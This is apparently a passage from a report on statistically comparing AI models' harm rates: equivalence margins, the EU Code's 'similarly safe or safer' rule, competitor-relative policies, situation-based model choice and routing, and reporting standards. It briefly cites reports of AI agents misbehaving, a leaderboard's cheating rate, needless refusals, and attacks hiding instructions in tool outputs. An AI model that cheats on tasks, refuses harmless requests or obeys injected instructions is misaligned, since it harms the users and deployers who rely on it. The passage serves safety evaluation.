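where $V=h_A(1-h_A)+h_B(1-h_B)$, as in the earlier sample-size formula. If both models have a 2% harm rate, $V$ is 0.0392, so showing equivalence within 1 point takes about 3,360 cases per model. For non-inferiority the multiplier is 6.18, because the measured difference can miss at only one end.

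| Harm rate of both models | Margin | Cases per model for equivalence | Cases per model for non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 620 | 450 |
| 2% | 2 points | 840 | 610 |
| 2% | 1 point | 3,360 | 2,420 |
| 2% | 0.5 points | 13,400 | 9,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 68,400 | 49,400 |

These figures assume that the models' true harm rates are equal. If the true rates are 2.25% and 1.75%, the models are still equivalent within 1 point, but showing it takes about 9,700 cases per model. With pairing, about 1,710 shared cases are enough if both models have a 2% harm rate and each also fails half of the cases the other fails.

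A poor judge is more dangerous in an equivalence test than in a test for a difference, because hiding a real difference can lead the tester to accept a false claim that the models are equally safe, rather than just fail to find the difference. For example, if a judge misses half the harmful responses from both models, measured rates within 1 percentage point of each other show only that the true rates are within 2 points. A badly matched auditor can also make different models look alike.

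### Equal on average, unequal in each situation

In the running example, A causes harm in 1% of chats and 3% of tool tasks, and B causes harm in 3% of chats and 1% of tool tasks. If a tester gives each model 3,360 cases, half of each kind, the average harm rates have about an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test with a margin of 1 point. With more cases, they are almost certain to pass. Yet the models differ by 2 points in both situations, which is twice the margin.

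Their averages are also equivalent only when tools make up between a quarter and three quarters of use. Averaging across models can hide differences in the same way. In Gringras's study, the average effect of the critic scaffold was within a 2-point margin, although GPT-5.2 and Mistral each lost 3.9 points.

Two models that are equivalent in every situation are also equivalent on average. If every $d_s$ is between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, so is any weighted average of them, so a buyer doesn't need to know the mix of situations. The tester also doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, because the models must pass in every situation, and a false pass in one isn't enough to establish the claim.

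To be shown equally safe, two models must pass the test in every situation. With ten situations and 80% power in each, two equally safe models pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes 97.8% power in each situation, which requires about 6,070 cases per model per situation. That makes 60,700 cases per model in total, 18 times as many as for comparing the averages alone.

A standard with a margin of 1 point on average and 2 points in each situation needs fewer cases, about 1,520 per model in each of ten situations, or 15,200 per model in total. Models A and B, whose differences are exactly at the limit, would still fail this standard at least 95% of the time.

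### Who should set the margin

Using a single margin for all kinds of harm is a mistake. A margin of 1 percentage point allows up to 10,000 extra harmful responses in a million uses. A company might reasonably accept that many slightly rude replies in return for a cheaper model, but no one could call 10,000 deaths negligible. The starting rate matters too. Going from 2% to 3% increases the rate of harmful responses by half, while going from 0.01% to 1.01% makes it 101 times as high.

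One way to choose a margin is to start from the number of extra harms that would be tolerable. Suppose a clinic has 50,000 conversations a year and could accept at most five more harmful responses. Its margin is 5 in 50,000, or 0.01 percentage points. If both models have a harm rate of 0.02%, showing equivalence takes about 340,000 cases per model, nearly seven years of the clinic's conversations. The clinic should then say that it can't show equivalence, instead of widening the margin until the test becomes feasible. Even if neither model fails in 1,000 cases, their harm rates could still differ by 0.37 percentage points.

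Developers shouldn't set the margin alone, because a wide margin makes it easier to advertise a new model as equally safe. The deployer knows more about the use and the severity of the harm, but it also gains from choosing a cheaper model. When the harm is serious, the people exposed to it should have a say, or a regulator should decide for them. Whoever sets the margin should do so before seeing the results.

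### The EU Code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) eases some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow this voluntary code to show that they meet the extra duties the EU's AI Act places on them. Independent experts wrote the code, and the EU published it in July 2025. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories.

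Providers make this comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. The reference model must have been on the market before the chapter's publication, or have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

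- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- There are no known differences, for example in safeguards or tendencies, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

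Lower scores are better here because the benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how often it causes harm. The Future of Life Institute's web version of the *Safety & Security Chapter* explicitly requires benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities. Comparing capabilities is a familiar method in the industry. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one already judged safe enough to release.

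If a model meets the conditions, its provider doesn't have to get an independent external evaluation for that risk, give outside evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of its safety report. If the model qualifies for every systemic risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly update of the report. The provider must still assess the risks itself and justify the comparison to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or take on the full duties.

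#### Benchmarks, margins and differences in use

The word "all" means that the provider judges benchmarks one by one, so a better score on one can't offset a worse score on another, as it could in an average. But this makes the margin of error very important. If two models are equally capable, each has an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. With ten independent benchmarks and no margin, the new model would pass only about once in 1,000 tries.

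The Code gives no number for this margin, or for the "sufficiently wide safety margin" it tells providers to allow for measurement error and missing information. A provider could read the rule as requiring only that the new model's score isn't significantly higher than the reference model's. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a score of 58% against the reference model's 50% would then pass (p = 0.11), although the true gap could be as large as 16 points.

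Non-inferiority is a better reading because it counts uncertainty against the new model, as the safety margin seems to require. The Code also calls for rigorous evaluations, and its glossary mentions large samples and statistical power as ways to show rigour. However, showing non-inferiority would take a lot of questions for what the Code calls "light-weight benchmarks". If both models score about 50%, showing that the new one is less than 2 points more capable takes about 7,700 questions without pairing.

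Differences in how two models are used count only partly in deciding whether they are equally safe. The text by Samwald and colleagues lists affordances among the differences that matter, and elsewhere gives access to tools as an example of an affordance. The Future of Life Institute version leaves affordances out of that list, though a change in tools could still be a reasonable ground to expect more risk. The Code also treats a model with different tools or safeguards as a separate version, and each comparison covers a single version. The Code requires test conditions to match the expected use.

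However, the rule does not require providers to compare harm rates by situation. Two models could score equally on every capability benchmark while one is more easily persuaded to help an attacker in long conversations. This difference would disqualify the new model only if the provider knew about it or had reasonable grounds to suspect it. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that evaluations of biological risk have focused on standard external deployment, with less consistent attention to other uses, such as special access for trusted customers.

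The comparison rule doesn't appear to have changed in 2026. The Commission's page mentions no revision of the Code, although the experts who led the drafting had called for regular updates, for instance every two years. However, the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gave guidance on who within a company is responsible for risk, but it doesn't define the margins in the comparison rule.

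### Company policies that refer to competitors

The Code's rule mostly suits comparisons with a company's own earlier models, because few companies know enough about a competitor's. Companies' own safety policies go further. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published policies consider risk relative to competitors' models. These were the provisions in October 2025:

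| Company | What it compares its model with | Wording for the size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A developer at or near a capability threshold without "equivalent" safeguards | "small" |
| OpenAI | A highly capable model without "comparable" safeguards | "meaningfully increase" |
| Google DeepMind | Publicly available models with weaker security | "meaningfully different" |
| Meta | What could happen without its model | "uniquely enable" |
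| Microsoft | Other tools and information, including open-weight models | "marginal capability uplift" |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | "material" |

None of these provisions sets a numerical margin or names a deployment situation, such as a language, a type of user or a set of tools. Meta's comes closest to naming one, since it refers to a specific threat scenario, but a scenario describes how harm could happen, not the conditions of ordinary use. OpenAI does promise, as safeguards, to stay more protective than the other developer and to acknowledge any change publicly.

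Anthropic and OpenAI argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if an equally capable model lacks them. This argument is plausible for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the least protected model, but it is much weaker for accidents. Suppose a competitor's model gives dangerous health advice in 0.01% of its one million conversations, or 100 times. A company with 100 million conversations then relaxes its safeguards, and its model's rate rises from 0.005% to 0.01%. The two models now have equal rates, but the company's model gives dangerous advice 5,000 more times than before. Williams and colleagues make the general point that accident risks grow with the number of users.

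They also doubt that companies can make these comparisons reliably. A company would have to measure a competitor's capabilities, judge safeguards that the competitor may keep secret, and show that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. The policies don't explain how to do any of this. If a company overestimates the competitor's capabilities or underestimates the competitor's safeguards, it may relax its own without good reason.

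European transport regulators require that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This baseline is stricter than the one in the AI companies' provisions, which allow a comparison with a model that has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

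Safety standards can slip if each new model is compared only with the one before it, even if every comparison is honest. Suppose a model has a harm rate of 2%, and each of the next five models is 1 percentage point more harmful than the last. A margin slightly above 1 point would allow all five, and the harm rate would rise to 7%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also warns that comparison with competitors could weaken standards collectively. Comparing every new model with the same fixed reference would stop this drift. The EU Code doesn't require a fixed reference, but it does require the provider to justify why each new model's risks are acceptable, however the model compares with others.

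## Choosing a model from results by situation

In the running example, A causes harm in 1% of chats and 3% of tool tasks, and B does the reverse. A buyer who knows this still has to decide which model to use. Here is how four decision rules treat the two models, where $t$ is the share of use that involves tools:

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected harm under the buyer's own mix | $(1+2t)$% | $(3-2t)$% | A if $t$ is below one half, B if above |
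| Best worst-case situation | 3% | 3% | Tie |
| Smallest maximum regret | 2 points | 2 points | Tie |
| Routing each use to the safer model | Chats | Tool tasks | Both, with 1% harm |

Regret is a model's harm rate in a situation minus the lowest rate of any candidate there. A's regret is zero in chats and 2 points in tool work, and B's is 2 points in chats and zero in tool work.

The worst-case and regret rules ignore the deployment mix, so they appeal to buyers who don't know theirs, but they can lead those buyers to a more harmful model. Suppose a third model, G, causes harm in 2.5% of both chats and tool tasks. Its worst case is 2.5% and its maximum regret is 1.5 points, so a buyer using either rule would choose G over A and B. For any mix, the better of A and B causes harm in at most 2% of uses, so a buyer who learned their mix could choose a model with a harm rate at least half a percentage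 point lower than G's.

The two cautious rules can also lead to different choices. Suppose B's harm rate in chats is 5% instead of 3%, and a third use is hard for both models, with 10% harm from A and 9% from B. The worst-case rule picks B because of that one-point gap. The regret rule picks A because its maximum regret is 2 points, compared with 4 for B. The regret rule is usually better, because a situation that is hard for every model is little help in deciding which one to buy.

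The worst-case rule is also sensitive to chance. If a model's true harm rate is 3% in each of 20 situations and a tester runs 100 cases in each, the model's worst measured rate will typically be 6% or 7%. Partially pooled estimates reduce this problem.

### A reversal between two Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, contains a real case to try the rules on. Anthropic sent each model single harmful and harmless requests in two settings: through the programming interface (API) with no system prompt, and on claude.ai with its system prompt. The table converts the published shares of harmless responses into harm rates:

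| | Harm rate, API | Harm rate, claude.ai | Needless refusals, API | Needless refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Opus 5 is safer than Fable 5.1 by 1.67 points on the API, but Fable 5.1 is safer by 0.99 points on claude.ai. If the published margins of error are 95% intervals and the results are independent, the margins on these differences are about 0.75 and 0.16 points, so neither difference is likely to be due to sampling error. Opus 5 is the better choice under the worst-case and regret rules. Under the expected-harm rule, Fable 5.1 is the better choice if more than 63% of a company's harmful requests come through claude.ai.

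However, Fable 5 beats Opus 5 in both settings and matches or beats Fable 5.1 in both, so this arithmetic is unnecessary if harm is the only concern. A buyer should start by dropping any model that another candidate matches or beats in every situation.

A model can win under any of the rules and still not be good enough to use. In the Norwegian comparison by Gautam and colleagues, the largest Borealis model was the best local candidate but passed only 21.7% of its runs. A buyer also needs a limit on acceptable harm.

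### When routing beats a single model

If a router sends a share $m$ of cases to the wrong model, those cases carry a 3% risk and the rest carry 1%, so the overall harm rate is

$$(1-m)\times1\%+m\times3\%=(1+2m)\%$$

The better single model has a harm rate of $1+2\min(t,\,1-t)$ percent. Routing therefore helps only if the router's error rate is below the share of the less common use. If chats and tools are used equally, the router only has to be right more than half the time. If 90% of use involves tools, B alone causes harm in 1.2% of uses, and the router must be wrong in fewer than 10% of cases to improve on that.

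A company that offers a chat window and a separate agent product can give each its own model and make no routing errors. Routing is harder when software has to infer the situation from the text of a request. Such routers are already common, and *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) lists GPT-5 and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry among commercial examples. At its launch in June, Fable 5 passed queries on some sensitive topics to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it did so in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes passed on harmless requests.

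The best evidence for routing comes from models that are good at different things. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, ran 12 open models on 38,869 queries. Some queries were ordinary tasks, and others tested security, such as refusing harmful requests or resisting malicious instructions. Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first on security and ninth on ordinary tasks. Their router estimates the probability $w$ that a query is security-sensitive, then scores each model as $(1-w)$ times its predicted usefulness plus $w$ times its predicted security, minus a penalty for cost.

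This router recovered 60.9% of the gap between choosing at random and choosing perfectly for every query. On queries from unfamiliar sources, the best version recovered 50.2%. An earlier router that used a single measure of quality did much worse on unfamiliar sources, where its recovery on security queries fell from 39.1% to 0.3%, about the same as choosing at random.

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) are more sceptical in *False Floors*. They trained routers on published safety results for 44 models and compared them with the single model with the lowest harm rate in the training data. On test requests from categories of harm missing from the training data, the median advantage of routing was zero, and the average was 0.7 points with two models to choose from and 3.1 points with all 44. In most of the groups of models they tried, the router sent every new request to the one model a buyer would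 have picked anyway.

When training and test requests came from the same categories, the router beat even the single model that looked best in hindsight. So routing seems to work in situations that a tester has already measured, but much less well in new ones.

A router also has to choose a model before it knows everything that will happen. In tests where an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent's tools return, Bhatti and Vaddina found that even a perfect router would reduce harm by at most two points if it had to choose before the attack arrived. *MultiTurnRoute* describes a related weakness in the routers it surveys, which treat each query separately and ignore the state of the conversation.

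### The operational profile

The expected-harm rule requires knowing the deployment mix. Software reliability engineers have long dealt with programs that are reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. They describe use with an operational profile, a probability distribution over the inputs a program receives in operation. A deployment mix is a coarse operational profile, with one probability for each situation.

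*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. It defines reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without a failure, under a given profile. If tasks are independent and the overall harm rate is $h$, the probability of no harm in $N$ tasks is $(1-h)^N$. Model A would have a 30% chance of getting through 100 uses without harm if 10% of those uses involved tools, but only a 6% chance if 90% did.

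Weights also apply at several levels, such as Python within coding and coding within all use. A Python developer and the company that sells the model can then weight the same test results differently.

The easiest way for a deployer to estimate its mix is to classify a random sample of its logs. Suppose 240 of 400 sampled uses involve tools. The estimated share is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 65%. The whole interval is above one half, so B is the better choice, by between 0.2 and 0.6 points. A few hundred uses are enough to choose between the models here, far fewer than the number of cases needed to test them.

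A new product has no logs, so the deployer has to use a pilot, records from the service that the product replaces, or public data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call OpenAI's report on how people use ChatGPT the most comprehensive public data of this kind, but it would be a poor substitute for a clinic's own records. If a tester measures harm per agent run, the deployer should count runs and not messages, because the units have to match. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' method also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, which isn't true of agents whose earlier steps affect later ones.

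Mixes change as users learn what a product can do. Suppose a company picks A when 30% of its use involves tools, which gives a harm rate of 1.6% against B's 2.4%. If tool use grows to 70%, the two rates swap. The company can find the switching point in advance. If A leads by $a$ points in chats and B leads by $b$ points in tool work, B becomes the better choice when the share of tool use exceeds

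$$t^*=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

In this example, the threshold for changing models is a tool share of one half. The company can monitor its tool share each month and change models when it crosses the threshold, without new safety tests, as long as the harm rates within each situation stay the same. Those rates may change, since later users' chats could differ a lot from those of early users, so the company should also retest occasionally on recent cases.

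Entirely new uses need new tests. Until those tests are run, the deployer can work out how much the new uses could change the comparison. If 10% of use is new and the models could differ there by up to 5 points either way, the overall difference could shift by about half a point in either direction, enough to reverse a choice based on a lead of 0.2 points.

### Severity and needless refusals

A harm rate counts a rude reply and a deleted database equally. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A model labelled 40.7% of them negligible and 3.4% severe. These user reports are not a random sample, but they suggest how much the incidents behind a single count can vary in severity.

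A deployer can include severity, and the cost of refusing harmless requests, by minimising a weighted loss:

$$L=\sum_s w_s\left(\sum_k c_k\,h_{k,s}+r\,u_s\right)$$

Here $h_{k,s}$ is the rate of harm of severity $k$ in situation $s$, $c_k$ is the weight for that severity, $u_s$ is the rate of needless refusals, and $r$ is their weight.

For the company with 30% tool use, A causes an average of 0.7 harms in chats and 0.9 in tool work per 100 uses, while B causes 2.1 and 0.3. A is better by simple count, with 1.6 harms to B's 2.4. But if a harm in tool work is ten times as bad as one in a chat, B is better, with a weighted total of 5.1 to A's 9.7. B is the better choice whenever that weight is above about 2.3. People who could never agree on an exact weight may well agree that it is above 2.3, which is enough to choose B.

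Needless refusals can matter as much. The safest of the 44 models in Bhatti and Vaddina's data refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. In Anthropic's figures for the API, Sonnet 5 has a lower harm rate than Fable 5.1, but it refuses 0.59% of sensitive, harmless requests while Fable 5.1 refuses essentially none. Suppose a product gets 10,000 sensitive requests, of which 100 are harmful. Choosing Sonnet 5 would avoid about two harmful responses and add about 58 needless refusals, so it is worthwhile only if one harmful response is worse than about 29 needless refusals. If 1,000 of the requests were harmful, that threshold would drop to about 2.7.

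The severity of the two extra responses matters too. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal drugs. Anthropic says it graded these conservatively, and that many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but gave procedural detail. A buyer who considers such answers minor would give them little weight, and Fable 5.1 would look better.

### The case for averages

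One argument for averages is that detecting a change in a model's lead between situations can take 16 times as many cases as detecting the lead itself. Few buyers can test that many, and a buyer who acts on noisy results for each situation may choose worse than one who follows the average. Bhatti and Vaddina's results support this argument. Once the requests changed, the model with the best overall record did about as well as a router.

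Averages also leave less room for selective reporting, because a single average defined in advance gives a sales team only one result to report. If two identical models, A and B, are tested in ten situations, A will almost certainly be ahead in at least one, and there is a 22% chance that at least one of its leads will be statistically significant. A's sales team can advertise a situation where A leads and omit the other nine.

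Developers of general-purpose models have another reason to use averages. Any list of what millions of people will do with a model will leave out some situations that matter, and a broad average at least doesn't depend on a single situation. Finally, when the weights match actual use, the average equals the expected number of harmful responses per use. A deployer who can run only one model, and cares equally about every harm, should want the model with the lowest average.

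The argument about data is right for small interactions. A buyer with few cases should rely mainly on the average and move away from it only as evidence about a situation accumulates, as partial pooling does. But an interaction as large as the one between A and B takes far fewer cases to detect, and an equally weighted average would never reveal it.

Averages also allow selective reporting, because someone has to choose the weights. A's developer could publish a test made up mostly of chats. Outsiders can't always check the weights, either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives each of nine AI companies an overall grade based on 37 indicators of their safety practices. Seven reviewers apply weights at their own discretion, and their individual grades are confidential. Readers can see grades for six domains but can't reproduce the overall grade. Testers can prevent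 selective reporting by preregistering the situations and weights and publishing every result, whether or not they also calculate an average.

A developer that is unsure how its model will be used has reason to publish results by situation and let deployers supply the weights. Averaging all situations equally assumes they are equally common, which is usually a bad guess. An average can also hide serious risks to small groups. If 1% of users write in a language where the harm rate is 20%, they add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall harm rate.

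The point about correct weights is consistent with the expected-harm rule, which is itself an average. But it only supports using an average weighted by one deployer's current mix of situations for that deployer, not a benchmark's average, whose weights come from how many prompts someone happened to write for each situation.

A deployer should choose by the average when it must use one model for everything, knows its mix of situations, isn't close to the mix at which the choice would change, and faces harms of similar severity. It should also use the average when the evidence of differences between situations is weak. If one model is safer in every situation, every rule, including the average, selects that model. A deployer should look beyond the average when one situation could bring severe harm, when it can assign models by situation with few errors, or when a group that accounts for a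 small share of use bears much of the risk.

### A minimum report

Buyers can apply these rules only if testers publish enough detail. The table lists the minimum for a comparison between models, and what Anthropic's September system card discloses about its tests of harmful requests:

| What to report | What the system card gives |
|---|---|
| The situations and how the tester chose them | Two settings that match real products, 16 policy areas and seven named languages, with single-message results mostly as totals |
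| Cases per situation | 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each for influence operations, but no number for single messages |
| Differences between models, with intervals | Intervals for each model's rate, but not for the differences |
| Severe failures, separately from the total | The topics behind Fable 5.1's higher harm rate and a typical example, but no separate rate |
| The judge and the auditor | Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user, but no named judge |
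| The weights behind any total | None for the overall rates |

This comparison is better than most published ones because it shows that the order of two models depends on the setting. A buyer can estimate an interval for the difference between two models from their separate intervals, but needs the results on each prompt to make a paired comparison. A company that works only in Korean, or never gets questions about drugs, also needs those results to recalculate the overall rates for its own use. Anthropic released *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) in November, so buyers now also need the equivalent figures for newer models.

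Gautam and colleagues propose a similar list and would add a statement of what the results don't establish, such as legal compliance. Besides naming the judge, a report should give its error rate on harmful responses separately, because overall accuracy can hide errors on the cases that matter. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) showed a model the expected behaviour and had it judge 54 responses. Its agreement with his labels ranged from 67% to 98% depending on the type of label, but it agreed with none of the labels that marked a response as risky. The pilot is tiny, and Reynolds warns against using it to rank vendors.

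If a product routes requests between models, its results also need to show which model answered. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators handled Fable 5 passing some requests to Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis included the substitute answers in a blended score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The blended score suits a buyer of the whole product, but comparing the underlying models requires knowing which answers came from each.

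Leaderboards can meet part of this standard with very little text. Gray Swan states that its headline cheating rate is a plain mean over scenarios, so readers know that each scenario counts equally. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. It keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. A tester can keep its items private and still publish each model's rate in every scenario, which would let buyers apply their own weights.
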